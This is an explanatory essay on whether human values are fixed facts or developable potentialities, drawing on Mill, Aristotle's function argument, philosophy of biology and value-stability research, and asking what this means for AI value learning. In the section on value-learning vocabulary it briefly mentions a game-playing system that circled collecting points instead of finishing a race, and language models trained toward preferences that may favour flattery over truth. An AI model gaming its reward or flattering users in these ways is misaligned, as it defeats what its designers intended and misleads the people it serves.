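# Whether human values are fixed facts or potentialities, and what that means for value learning

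## What does it mean to call human values facts or potentialities?

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill compared human nature to "a tree, which requires to grow and develop itself on all sides" through forces within it, rather than "a machine to be built after a model" to do exactly the work prescribed for it. His contrast is part of a long dispute about human values, meaning the things people care about and the standards they choose by. Some theorists treat a person's values as facts about that person now, which an observer can discover. Others, including Aristotle and Mill, think an account of what is good for people has to include what they could become. The dispute now matters in practice because engineers build systems that infer what people want from what they do and then act on the result.

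Mill argued against conformity on the grounds that judgement, perception and even moral preference are exercised only in choosing, and grow with use as muscles do. A person whom custom steers into a perfectly good life has therefore still lost something. He imagined automatons that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles and even say prayers. Exchanging living people for them would be a loss, he wrote, even though his contemporaries, measured against what they might have been, were only "starved specimens of what nature can and will produce".

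In the same chapter, Mill wrote that people who conform for long enough choose only among things commonly done, and by neglecting their own nature end up with "no nature to follow". Anyone who inferred their values from an accurate record of their choices would conclude that they prefer what is customary. Mill would have taken that preference as a sign of stunting, and he compared such people to trees clipped into pollards. But his diagnosis assumes that they had the potential to develop differently, which their choices alone cannot confirm.

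### Two views and three questions

On the behavioural view, a person's values are facts about them now, shown in what they do, choose or report. On the developmental view, what is good for people depends partly on capacities and concerns they have not yet developed. The name "developmental view" appears in the Cosmos Institute's essay *The Model and the Tree*, which applies Mill's image to AI and contrasts it with a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell proposes that a machine should aim only to realise human values, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them mainly from human behaviour. The Cosmos Institute replies, "Conduct reveals who we have been, not who we are trying to be."

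The two views are logically compatible, because the behavioural view concerns what a person's values are and the developmental view concerns what is good for the person. The disagreement begins when people fail to distinguish what someone values now, what would be good for them, and what a machine should take as evidence.

What people value now is a question for psychology. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in defining values as stable, abstract goals that motivate people and guide their lives. Schwartz arranged ten values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Defining values as stable is a substantial assumption. The paper also describes how people drift towards situations that suit their values, and how what they do there strengthens those values.

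What is good for people can differ from what they choose, and Iason Gabriel gives several reasons why in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). People harm themselves through ignorance or addiction, and they lower their hopes to fit their circumstances. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that someone who has known mostly misfortune may accept deprivation more readily than someone raised in comfort. Even an accurate survey of what that person wants could understate what would be good for them.

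*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) sets out four broad families of philosophical theories about what is good for a person. Hedonists identify the good life with happiness and the absence of suffering. Desire theorists identify it with getting what one wants, which keeps a person's good close to their present values, though many of them count only informed desires. Objective-list theorists name goods, such as friendship and understanding, that benefit people whether or not they want them. Perfectionists look to virtue and the excellent exercise of characteristically human capacities. The developmental view fits most naturally with perfectionism but does not depend on it. A hedonist, for example, can agree that people may acquire new capacities for enjoyment and that a life without them would contain less pleasure.

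Answering the other two questions does not settle the question of evidence. A doctor can use a patient's pulse as evidence of health without thinking that health consists in having a certain pulse. Similarly, one can treat behaviour as evidence of a person's good without thinking that their good consists in what they choose. Mill held that the only evidence that anything is desirable is that people do desire it, while also believing in growth. Russell's principle about behaviour also concerns sources of information, so on its own it does not rule out the developmental view.

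The Cosmos Institute's argument needs the stronger claim that no amount of behavioural data can capture what people have not yet become. That is plausible for one person's record but less so for the records of many people, since a forester who has never watched a particular acorn sprout can still predict what it will become from having watched others. Gabriel identifies a different limit, which is that no amount of data about what people do can establish what anyone ought to do, because everyone in the data could be mistaken.

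### Why a fact need not be fixed

Facts can change and potentialities can be fixed, although contrasting the two suggests otherwise. A person's weight, for example, is a fact that changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* entry points out that the question of how much the philosopher David Hume weighed has no definite answer until someone specifies a time. Some philosophers treat human nature in the same way, as the set of traits that humans generally share in a given period. One of them, Edouard Machery, holds that dark skin stopped being part of human nature about 7,000 years ago, if that is when human skin colour became varied. So a person can accept the behavioural view and still expect everyone's values to be different in ten years.

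Potentialities can last as long as the thing that has them. A wine glass is breakable for as long as it exists, even when nobody drops it. Other potentialities disappear early, as when boiling an acorn leaves it unable to become an oak. A statement about a potentiality is itself a statement of fact. "This acorn can become an oak" is false of a pebble but true of a sound acorn today, before any oak has grown from it.

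Once the question of whether values are fixed is set aside, the two sides still disagree about how much weight to give an unrealised capacity. Someone on the behavioural side can accept that a man who hates music could learn to love it, but deny that this has any bearing on his good until he does. Someone on the developmental side thinks the capacity already counts for something. More facts about the man would not obviously settle the disagreement, because the two may agree on all of them.

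### Three senses of "nature"

The word "nature" is ambiguous in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes five traditional uses of "human nature", and an acorn can illustrate the three that matter most for values. The acorn's nature can mean whatever in it disposes it to grow into an oak and not a beech. It can mean the developed form, the full-grown oak, which Aristotle regarded as the goal of the acorn's growth. Or it can mean a standard, the form that a member of the kind ought to reach. We can call a stunted oak defective, rather than just small, only if we use "nature" to mean a standard.

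These claims need different kinds of support. A botanist can investigate the blueprint by experiment and the developed form by watching oaks grow, but neither method establishes the standard. Most acorns never become trees because animals eat them or they rot, and these outcomes are also potentialities of the acorn. Anyone who singles out the oak as the acorn's nature is already preferring one potentiality over others.

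Aristotle had a reason for the preference, since he believed that natural things have ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, evolutionary biology instead studies variation across populations and does not treat any end state as the natural one. The entry adds that even for people reflecting on their own form of life, "there is no automatic move from explanatory to normative significance". The classic attempt to justify that move is Aristotle's function argument, which derives the human good from the excellent exercise of characteristically human capacities.

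With humans, it is easy to miss the step from what people can become to what they ought to become. An infant can learn a language, adults generally speak one, and almost everyone agrees that a child ought not to grow up without one. These three thoughts are easy to mistake for one. Yet people can also become skilled at cruelty, and nobody concludes that they ought to. Mill saw this difficulty when he wrote that strong desires make a person capable "perhaps of more evil, but certainly of more good".

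The blueprint also fits humans less well than it fits acorns. Human reasoning depends so heavily on teaching and contact with other people that a blueprint inside the infant could not account for it, so Mill's "inward forces" are at most part of the explanation.

### The vocabulary of value learning

Researchers who design AI systems discuss human values in terms largely taken from economics. A preference ranks one option above another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that this ranking may stand for a disposition to choose the option, for liking it more, or for a considered judgement in its favour. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices.

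*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Wanting a train ticket is not a value in this sense, but caring about the person you are taking the train to see may be. Gabriel instead uses the word for facts about what is good or bad and what people ought to promote. Because "values" can mean either what a person happens to care about or what is worth caring about, debates about "human values" shift between the two.

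A reward function assigns each outcome or action a number representing how good it is. Designers can write one by hand, but handwritten goals tend to leave out something important. In Gabriel's example, a system trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game circled endlessly collecting points and never finished the race. In value learning, the system instead uses evidence to infer what people value. In inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, the system observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, people judge which of a model's answers is better, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they favour.

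Both methods rely on preferences, but Laukkonen and colleagues observe that users may prefer flattery to truth and a quick answer to real understanding. Satisfying such preferences can work against the user.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that the resulting preferences are sometimes incomplete. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure one without political freedom may find that neither option is better, but that the two are not equal either. If that is right, then on some questions a person has no preference yet for an observer to find. This is a difficulty for a behavioural view on which every question has a definite answer. It does not by itself support the developmental view, because a preference formed on the spot need not be growth of any kind.

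### Maya

Suppose someone recorded how Maya spent 100 evenings. She scrolled on her phone on 80 of them and read a book on the other 20. She says she wants to become a reader.

Her situation is common. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) describes an experiment in which the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Without being paid to, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. Brown treats such cases as conflicts between first-order desires, which are simply wants, and second-order desires, which are wants about what to want. Maya has a first-order desire to scroll, and she may also have a second-order desire not to want to.

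The behavioural view counts reports as well as acts, so Maya's current values include both a pull towards the phone and her stated wish to be someone who reads. The view alone does not determine which should prevail. If only her acts counted, the answer would be that she prefers scrolling, though acts do not always favour the phone, since setting a limit is an act too. The 80 evenings are hard to interpret in any case. Brown recalls Sen's point that seeing a smoker light up does not show whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or ashamed of buying another pack.

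Maya's feed also helped produce the record. According to *Behavior Latticing* (2026), optimising for clicks, likes and time spent on an item is still standard practice in recommender systems, although research has found that it can leave users significantly worse off. A system that learned Maya's values from that record would partly learn how well an earlier system had held her attention.

On the developmental view, the record and the statement together still leave out concerns that Maya may not have yet, such as a practised reader's ear for style or patience for a book that takes a month. If acquiring these concerns would make her life better, they bear on what is good for her now. But Maya could presumably also become a chess player or a heavier scroller, and the developmental view alone does not determine which of these changes would be better for her.

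Maya's statement makes the case easier because it gives both sides a reason to favour the books. If she had never made it, a behavioural theorist would see no sign in her 100 evenings that she wanted to change, and would have no reason to think reading matters to her more than the 20 evenings she spent on it suggest. A developmental theorist could still believe that she would be better off as a reader, but would have to argue for this from something other than what Maya has said or done.

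## How fixed are human nature and human values?

A developmental theorist who thinks Maya would be better off as a reader might argue that humans share a nature and that reading develops something in it. A defender of the behavioural view can also appeal to human nature, claiming that people care about much the same things underneath their differences, so enough observation will uncover them. Both arguments depend on human nature having definite contents. Since the 1950s, many biologists and philosophers of biology have denied that it does, at least in the sense earlier thinkers had in mind.

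### Why species have no essence

The biologist Ernst Mayr and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species has no essence, meaning a property that determines what belongs to a kind and explains what its members are like. Gold does have an essence of this sort. Any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it is and however it came to exist, and the number of protons explains why gold looks and behaves as it does. Mayr called the view that species have essences "typological thinking", and Hull called it "essentialism".

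The argument against a human essence starts from variation. Mutation and recombination keep producing organisms that differ from their parents, and natural selection depends on those differences. So even if every living human had a certain trait, someone in the next generation might lack it. Hull pointed out that some people have no legs, or no capacity for language, and are still human. Looking for the essence in the genes does not help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that different gene networks can produce the same trait, so a trait that everyone shares need not come from a gene that everyone shares.

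Biologists who define species by descent hold that people are human because of their ancestry. Samuels (2012), in *Science and Human Nature*, imagines an atom-for-atom duplicate of Barack Obama on a distant planet. If an inner essence made things human, the duplicate would be human even if it shared no ancestors with anyone on Earth. It would not be human if species are defined by descent. Hull concluded that there is no such thing as human nature.

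The philosopher Elliott Sober criticised what he called the "natural state model", in which each organism tends towards a form natural to its species and reaches it unless something interferes. Aristotle used this model to explain differences between animals. Evolutionary biologists do not use it because they recognise no natural end state.

Suppose cuttings from a single plant grow tall in a valley but stay short on a mountain. The plant's genes contribute to both heights, and nothing in them makes the tall form the real one. Likewise, humans may develop generosity under some conditions and selfishness under others, which makes it hard to justify saying that people are naturally generous and that hardship makes them selfish, or the reverse.

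None of this makes human values easy to change. Samuels notes that even if a thing's nature defines its kind, that nature might change easily, and the thing would then no longer belong to the kind. A trait can also be hard to change without defining a kind. An adult's first language, for example, is very hard to erase, though no particular language defines a human being. So Hull could be right about essences while people's values remained the same for thousands of years.

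### Fixed, typical and purposeful

People who call a trait natural often mean several things at once. Stotz and Griffiths, in *A Developmental Systems Account of Human Nature* (2018), describe an everyday theory of animal natures that links three properties. A natural trait is supposed to be fixed, meaning that changes in the environment hardly affect it. It is also supposed to be typical of the species and to serve a purpose.

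Whether a trait is fixed, whether it is typical and whether it is useful are biologically independent questions. An extra finger is fixed but neither typical nor useful. Tooth decay is common but serves no purpose and depends heavily on diet. Tanning protects the skin, but how much a person tans depends on exposure to the sun. Stotz and Griffiths compare the everyday idea of a nature with the everyday idea of heat. Whether an object feels hot depends on its temperature, the quantity of heat in it and how well it conducts heat, and physicists made progress by separating these.

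The confusion affects how people think about values. English speakers often say that a trait is "in the DNA" to mean that it is part of something's nature. Stotz and Griffiths cite psychological research in which people who attributed a trait to genes saw it as harder to change and more natural, and tended to ignore its other causes. Someone who hears that competitiveness is in our DNA may therefore conclude that everyone is competitive, that nobody can help it, and that people are meant to be that way, although each of these claims needs its own evidence.

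### What could replace an essence

The most modest replacement is the philosopher Edouard Machery's changeable list of shared traits. He includes only traits that people have because of evolution, not those they owe to social learning. But learning contributes to nearly everything people do, and whole populations have evolved in surroundings that earlier generations had altered, so it is hard to say whether a trait such as cooperativeness belongs on the list.

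Because a list also explains nothing, Samuels proposes that human nature consists of the mechanisms that produce typical human psychology, which researchers can discover by experiment. These include the systems behind vision and memory, as well as ways of learning that depend on support from other people. He calls such mechanisms a causal essence. Unlike the essence that Hull rejected, a causal essence can be missing in some humans, because it is meant to explain what people are generally like, not to determine who is human.

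Even basic psychological mechanisms can depend on upbringing. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Samuels cites evidence that the strength of the illusion depends on the environment people grew up in, though many psychologists had assumed that everyone sees it. Heyes (2018), in *Human Nature, Natural Pedagogy, and Evolutionary Causal Essentialism*, argues more generally that cultural evolution has shaped distinctively human ways of thinking. If so, identifying human nature with psychological mechanisms does not separate it from culture.

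Stotz and Griffiths argue that human nature is the whole system that produces human lives, including genes, the chemical changes that regulate genes, and the surroundings that each generation builds for the next. On this view, human nature explains differences between people as well as similarities. If people in one society grow up valuing honour above comfort and people in another do not, the same theory should account for both. The view also implies that human nature could be radically different at different times.

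A theory of human nature that includes everything may explain very little. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, starting from similar premises, suggests giving up the term "human nature". In *How the mind grows*, Griffiths and Stotz (2000) treated human nature as a description of how development generally turns out, not an explanation of why. In their later work, they want an account of human nature to explain why as well. One reason to keep the term is that people will go on drawing moral conclusions from human nature whatever philosophers decide, and an accurate account may displace a false one.

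Samuels's account and Stotz and Griffiths's account both imply that what people come to value depends partly on their surroundings. This agreement matters more to the dispute about values than their differences do. If both are right on this point, a record of people's present values also reflects those surroundings, which supports the developmental view's factual claim that people could develop differently. Neo-Aristotelian philosophers also want a standard of human flourishing, and they mostly look for it outside evolutionary biology.

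### Why infancy matters

Humans depend on care for an unusually long time, and the zoologist Adolf Portmann thought this was the source of their flexibility. A newborn human is as helpless as the young of species that stay in a nest, but its eyes and ears already work, as they do in species whose young can soon fend for themselves. Its brain is less than 30 per cent of adult size and keeps growing at the fetal rate for a year, so it develops rapidly while the child is already watching and listening to other people. Portmann called the care that surrounds the infant a "social uterus".

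*Human Brain Development*, an article in Neuroscience News, reports a study of 140 mammal species that complicates this account. Human brains at birth were just under 25 per cent of their adult size, the lowest percentage of any primate in the study. But the newborn brain was about as large as expected, and the percentage was low mainly because the brain grows so much after birth. Few steps in brain development had moved from before birth to after it. The researchers concluded that humans' greater plasticity probably did not result from being born less developed than other primates.

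The study is still consistent with the brain being plastic and developing over years among other people. *Human nature and cognitive-developmental niche construction* (2010) argues that the most distinctive thing about humans is the combination of a plastic brain and surroundings that earlier generations have built up for learning. For example, writing is only about 5,000 years old, which is too recent for humans to have evolved a capacity specifically for reading, yet most children can learn to read if somebody teaches them.

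A trait can be malleable in childhood and stable later. A baby can learn any language as its first, but an adult cannot replace that first language with another. Values might be similar, easily shaped in childhood and hard to revise by forty. If so, the developmental view applies more to children than to adults, though Maya's wish to become a reader suggests that adults are still developing too.

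### The case for a shared evolved psychology

Evolutionary psychologists such as John Tooby and Leda Cosmides think this emphasis on plasticity misses a deeper uniformity. Humans generally have two lungs and one stomach because they inherit developmental programmes that build them, and Tooby and Cosmides claim that the mind also has organs built by inherited programmes. In their account, each mental organ evolved to solve a problem that human ancestors faced repeatedly, and the programmes have been the same in everyone since the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. They call these programmes human nature. On this view, human customs vary because people with the same psychology live in different circumstances.

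The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several objections to the claim that humans share an evolved psychology. Shared anatomy gives this claim limited support, because having two lungs is like having emotions in general, whereas evolutionary psychologists claim that people share mental states with particular contents. The developmental programmes that evolution has preserved best tend to be very old, and humans share them with many other animals. Natural selection does not have to give every member of a group the same psychology, because different types can persist together. There is also no good reason to think that psychological evolution stopped in the Pleistocene.

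These objections are stronger against the idea that human psychology is uniform and finished than against the idea that people have evolved tendencies. Evolution has probably had some influence on how people feel about their children or about being cheated. But even if everyone had the same psychology, they might still have different values, just as people share a capacity for language but speak thousands of languages.

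### Evolved intuitions as a definition of "human values"

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a 2026 post on the AI research website Alignment Forum, proposes basing value learning on this theory. A system needs some definition of human values in order to learn them. The best-known proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is to use what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. According to the post, nobody can say whether this would produce a single answer. The post therefore defines human values as humans' evolved preferences about outcomes.

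Some of the preferences serve the individual and close relatives, such as the wish to have all the money in the bank. The others are compromises that let people live together, such as the recognition that most of that money belongs to someone else. Evolutionary moral psychology, the study of how such compromises evolved, is supposed to predict what people care about and when their intuitions will go wrong. This is meant as a definition and a starting point. According to the post, much of the present field consists of plausible hypotheses that are hard to test.

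The definition is attractive partly because it gives a learning system evidence besides individual choices. If people in a rich city overeat, the system could consider that a taste for sugar and fat evolved when both were scarce, so it would not have to infer that they value being ill. The definition is also purely descriptive, since it concerns what humans tend to judge good and leaves open whether they are right.

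The post acknowledges that evolved intuitions give only a partial ordering of outcomes, which means that they rank some pairs of outcomes and leave others unranked. Take three futures:

- **E**, in which AI kills everyone;
- **R**, in which society gives priority to individual rights;
- **C**, in which society gives priority to group cohesion.

The intuitions put R and C above E but do not rank R against C. A utility function *u*, which gives each future a number, fits the intuitions if *u*(R) and *u*(C) are both greater than *u*(E). The values 0, 1 and 2 for E, R and C fit, but so do 0, 2 and 1, or 0, 1 and 1,000. An AI system maximising the first function would choose cohesion over rights, and one maximising the second would choose the opposite. If there were ten futures that the intuitions did not rank at all, all 3,628,800 possible strict orderings would fit.

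So the definition rules out catastrophes but leaves most political and personal questions unanswered. The post accepts this, and recommends keeping options open and avoiding irreversible choices. It also expects societies in different circumstances to reach different compromises, so a system could not work out the answer from human evolution alone. The theory would give Maya little help, because people did not evolve a preference between novels and phones, and it does not rank the evolved tendencies that each might engage.

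A more serious problem arises when evolved preferences no longer suit the environment. In the post's example, AI systems must decide whether to respect people's actual taste for sugar or the taste they would have if they had evolved for modern life. The post says that evolutionary psychology does not settle this, and suggests asking what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "also were more evolved", though perhaps only up to a point. That brings back the idealisation the definition was meant to replace.

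The post is also inconsistent about whether human values are people's intuitions or the reproductive success that explains them. It recognises that people readily extend moral concern to machines that seem intelligent, but calls this a maladaptive mistake, because humans build such machines and don't need to form alliances with them. One commenter replied that a sentient being's suffering matters, and that people shouldn't abandon this conviction because evolution disfavours it. If human values are the intuitions themselves, the commenter's conviction should count as one of them. Dismissing it requires treating reproductive success as the standard, and hardly anyone values that above everything else.

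The choice of evolutionary psychology also matters for value learning. Narvaez et al. (2022) describe the broad field as a blend of approaches that includes research on cultural evolution and developmental systems. A system that drew on Tooby and Cosmides would look for one psychology beneath human variety, while one that drew on Stotz and Griffiths would treat that variety as part of what it had to learn.

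### Two kinds of stability

Psychologists can measure how long people's values last, whatever their origin. But Schwartz's definition of values as stable goals is ambiguous, because "stable" could mean that people's rank order stays the same or that their average does. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe rate the importance of tradition from 1 to 6, and at age 20 they answer 2, 3 and 4. If they answer 3, 4 and 5 at age 40, their rank order is the same, although all of them care more about tradition than before. If they answer 4, 3 and 2 instead, their average is the same, but their order has reversed.

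Only a longitudinal study, which questions the same people repeatedly, can measure whether people keep their rank order. Researchers usually report a correlation between the first set of answers and a later one, where 1 means people have kept their relative positions exactly. Some of the shortfall from 1 is measurement noise. If a questionnaire would give a correlation of 0.8 even when nobody had changed, an observed correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a true one of about 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75.

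When people's values change, they seem to change in a pattern. In *The Structure of Intraindividual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009) used longitudinal data to test whether changes follow Schwartz's circle, which places compatible values near each other and conflicting values opposite each other. When people came to care more about one value, they tended to care more about its neighbours too and less about its opposites. A learning system might therefore anticipate some changes, but it could not use this pattern to predict which value will change first.

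Twin studies instead examine why people differ from one another. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. Researchers can therefore estimate heritability, the proportion of the differences between people that genetic differences account for, by doubling the gap between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If identical twins' scores for tradition correlated at 0.45 and fraternal twins' at 0.25, the estimate would be 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40. Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020) review such research in *Beyond Culture and the Family* and conclude that genes contribute to differences in values, as do experiences that twins in the same family do not share.

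The average level of a heritable trait can change. Height is highly heritable, yet average height rose considerably in many countries during the twentieth century as nutrition and health improved. Taller parents still tended to have taller children, so the rank order remained while the average rose. Values could behave the same way, so high heritability would not show that a society's values cannot change.

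The World Values Survey, which has questioned people in many countries since 1981, is suited to studying averages. It generally interviews new people in each round, so researchers can use it to compare the answers of people born in the 1950s and the 1980s, but not to find out whether a particular person changed their mind. From a single round, they can't tell whether a difference between those groups reflects when people were born or how old they are. They have to follow each birth cohort through later rounds, and even then they need further assumptions, because a person's age is always the survey year minus the birth year.

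Ronald Inglehart, the political scientist who founded the survey, made this kind of comparison with western European data in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (2008). Younger cohorts valued self-expression more and economic and physical security less than older ones. They did not come to resemble their elders as they aged, and Inglehart attributed much of the overall shift to younger people replacing older ones. A society's average values can therefore change substantially over a few decades even if most of its members keep the values they formed when young.

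## How does Aristotle derive the human good from human capacities?

Researchers can measure how a society's values change over forty years without being able to say whether the change was an improvement. Aristotle thought people could judge this by asking what human capacities are for. His argument takes up about a page of the *Nicomachean Ethics* and relies on an account of capacities that he gave elsewhere, mainly in the *Metaphysics* and *De Anima* (*On the Soul*).

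### Capacities and their exercise

The Megarians, a rival school, held that a thing can do something only while it is doing it. Aristotle replied that a builder would then lose the art of building at every break and regain it when work resumed, and people would go blind whenever they shut their eyes. So someone can have a capacity, or potentiality, without using it, and using it is the corresponding actuality. Aristotle thought actuality was too basic to define, so he explained it by analogy. Building stands to being able to build as waking stands to sleeping, or as seeing stands to having sight with one's eyes shut.

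Potentiality comes in degrees. Suppose that Tom has never studied Greek, Sara has learned it but is asleep, and Nikos is telling a story in it. Tom is a potential speaker only because he is human and humans can learn languages. Sara can speak Greek whenever she wants once she wakes up. Nikos is exercising that ability. Aristotle draws this distinction using knowledge of grammar as his example. Burnyeat, a scholar of ancient philosophy, calls a condition like Tom's first potentiality and one like Sara's second potentiality.

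Tom would need a teacher and many changes to gain the ability Sara already has, while Sara only has to start talking to use it. Aristotle thought it wrong to say that using a skill alters a person, since a builder who starts building has not become something else. Maya, who scrolled on 80 evenings and read on 20, can already read a novel, so in that respect she resembles Sara. But if she lacks the patience for a book that takes a month, she resembles Tom, and she won't gain that patience tonight just by wanting it.

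Aristotle counts only some of what could happen to a thing as its potentialities. Earth is not potentially a human being, because too much would have to happen to it first. Bricks are potentially a house once nothing needs to be added to them, removed or changed. He even denied that wine is potentially vinegar or that a living man is potentially a corpse, on the grounds that these are corruptions and only incidental to the thing. So he could deny that rotting is as much a potentiality of the acorn as growing into an oak. But to call one outcome a development and another a corruption, he must already know what the thing is supposed to be, so his concept of potentiality cannot supply that standard by itself.

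Aristotle also separated movements from activities. A movement, such as losing weight or building a house, aims at a result and is incomplete until it reaches that result. Ross explains in *Aristotle* that the bricks' capacity to become a house is realised only during building, and once the house is finished there is nothing left to realise. An activity, such as seeing, is complete at every moment. Someone who is seeing has already seen, whereas someone who is learning Greek has not yet learned it. Aristotle classed living well as an activity.

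Finally, Aristotle held that capacities exist for the sake of their exercise. Animals "have sight that they may see", and teachers think they have succeeded when they can show a pupil at work. This means that a capacity is worth having mainly for what a person does with it, and that one never used has not served its purpose, which gives proponents of the developmental view a reason to care about unrealised capacities.

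### The argument

According to Aristotle, nearly everyone agrees that the highest good is *eudaimonia*, which translators render as happiness or flourishing, and that it means living well. They disagree about what living well is. The same man may identify it with health when he is ill and with wealth when he is poor. Aristotle adds that the highest good must be final, meaning that people choose it for itself and never for the sake of something else, and self-sufficient, meaning that it makes a life lack nothing. Flourishing meets both conditions, but he admits that calling it the highest good sounds like a platitude. To say what it consists in, he asks what the function of a human being is, and argues roughly as follows:

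1. If something has a function, its good lies in performing that function well.
2. Human beings have a function.
3. The human function is an active life of the part of the soul that has reason.
4. Performing a function well means performing it with the excellence proper to it.
5. So the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with excellence, and if there are several excellences, with the best and most complete.

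Aristotle then adds "in a complete life", because one good day does not make anyone happy.

The English words "virtue" and "soul" are misleading here. "Virtue" and "excellence" both translate the Greek word *aretē*, which applies to eyes and horses as well as to people. In *De Anima*, Aristotle treats the soul as the organised set of capacities that makes a body a living one, and he writes that if an eye were an animal, sight would be its soul.

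### Do human beings have a function?

Aristotle supports the second premise mostly with questions. He asks whether carpenters and tanners could have functions while a human being has none, and whether we may suppose that the whole person has a function, as eyes, hands and feet do. The inference is weak. Every player in an orchestra has an instrument, but the orchestra has none of its own. A carpenter has a function because people want things made of wood, and an eye has one because of what it does for an animal. Neither explanation applies to human beings as such, since nobody employs them just for being human and they are not organs of anything larger.

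Aristotle's defenders can reply that parts have functions only because the whole does something. An eye serves an animal that lives by finding its way around, so it would make little sense to assign a function to the eye while denying that the animal has any characteristic activity. This is a fair point, but it supports only staying alive as the characteristic human activity, since a heart would pump just as well for someone who never reasoned.

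A better defence relies on *De Anima* instead of the carpenter comparison. A living thing exists by being alive in a particular way, and its function is that way of living. Charles's *Actuality and potentiality in Metaphysics Θ* describes one reading of Aristotle on which the human function is "being alive in a given reason-involving way". This reading doesn't require anyone to have made human beings for a purpose, and it makes the second premise easy to accept.

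The first premise then becomes harder to accept. It seems obvious that a good flute-player is one who plays well, because a flute-player's "function" is something people want done. If a function is only what a creature characteristically does, it is less obvious that doing it well is the creature's good. Aristotle needs both senses of the word, and some modern philosophers try to connect them by arguing that a description of a species' form of life already contains standards for its members.

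Ober and Tasioulas (2024) similarly argue in *AI Ethics with Aristotle* that Aristotle's conception of human nature includes evaluation from the start, so he does not derive what ought to be from what merely is. They add that this conception doesn't require an outmoded belief in natural purposes. On this reading, Aristotle avoids a logical mistake, but his function argument can prove less. People who disagree about what it is for a human life to go well will also disagree about human nature, so they can't settle their dispute by appealing to it. Ober and Tasioulas accept that any account of human nature is open to revision.

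It is also unclear how far modern biology threatens the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Aristotle's ethics builds on the description of humans as rational animals, but that scholars cannot be sure he meant it as a biological claim. If he was instead describing human life from the perspective of someone living it, Hull's argument against species essences would not be enough to refute him.

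### Why reason?

Aristotle reaches the third premise by elimination. Plants also feed and grow, and horses and oxen also perceive, so none of these activities is peculiar to humans, which leaves reason. But cooking, borrowing money and torturing prisoners are also peculiar to humans, and nobody thinks that the human good lies in doing all of them well. It is also hard to see why being peculiar to humans matters. If we found another rational species, reasoning would not become any less important in human lives.

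Aristotle allowed that other beings, like humans or superior to them, might have the power of thought, so he probably did not mean that reason matters because only humans have it. In *De Anima* he arranges the capacities of living things in a series, each presupposing the ones before it, and compares this to how a square contains a triangle. Animals have the capacities of plants and also perceive, and humans have all of these and also think. His defenders can argue from this that reason changes how people do everything else. For example, people eat, but they also fast, follow recipes and wait until their guests have sat down.

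The *Nicomachean Ethics* supports this reading, since Aristotle says that appetites and desires share in reason when they listen to it, as a person might heed a father's advice. The rational life therefore includes being angry at the right things and wanting the right amount of wine. It need not be a life spent on philosophy, although his phrase "the best and most complete" excellence leaves this open. The phrase could mean a single best activity, such as contemplation, in which case few people flourish, or all the excellences together, in which case many kinds of life could qualify.

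Aristotle's own use of these ideas is a reason for caution. He defended slavery by claiming that some people were slaves by nature, and Ober and Tasioulas call his views on slaves and women "grotesquely mistaken". They argue that the general framework survives these errors, and they may be right. But Aristotle thought deeply about human capacities and still mistook the social arrangements around him for facts about what people could become.

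### Being a good human and having a good life

Even if all this is right, what makes someone good *as* a human might not be good *for* them. A good lyre-player may be poor, lonely and sick of music. Aristotle says that a horse's excellence makes it good at running, carrying its rider and standing its ground when the enemy attacks, but the horse would be better off away from the battle.

The usual reply begins with the point that a lyre-player has a life apart from music, which can go badly while the music goes well, but nobody has a life apart from their human life. This removes one source of conflict between being good at something and having a good life, but not all of them, since a soldier who acts bravely and dies at twenty has still lost a great deal.

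Aristotle would agree about the soldier's loss, because he thought flourishing requires friends, enough money and some luck as well as virtue. His example is Priam, the king of Troy, who prospered for most of his life and then lost nearly everything in old age. Aristotle wrote that nobody would call a virtuous man happy amid the greatest sufferings unless they were "maintaining a thesis at all costs". He considered excellent activity the main part of a good life, but thought misfortune could still ruin such a life.

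Aristotle also thought that good people enjoy acting well. We do not call a man just if he takes no pleasure in acting justly, or generous if he resents every gift he makes. For someone with such a character, justice is one of the things that make life worth living, so being good and living well mostly coincide. This is probably the best reply, but it works only for people who already have that character. An unjust man who hears the argument will find no reason in his present desires to be just. Aristotle accepted this, and said that students would benefit from lectures on ethics only if they had grown up with good habits.

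### Becoming good by acting

Aristotle argues that nature gives people the capacity to acquire virtues, but not the virtues themselves. People have sight before they use it, but they become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. No one can train a stone to rise, even by throwing it into the air ten thousand times, because a stone cannot learn. People can learn, but practice may make them better or worse, just as playing the lyre produces both good and bad lyre-players. They therefore need teachers, and Aristotle says the habits they form when young make "all the difference".

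If people become just by doing just acts, it seems they must already be just to begin. Aristotle answers this puzzle with another example from grammar. Someone can produce a correct sentence by luck, or at another person's suggestion, without knowing grammar. Similarly, a child who shares a cake because her mother told her to has done what a generous person would do, but she has not yet done it generously.

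For Aristotle, a person acts virtuously only if she knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm and unchanging character. He contrasts this with crafts, where a well-made shoe is good whatever the shoemaker was thinking.

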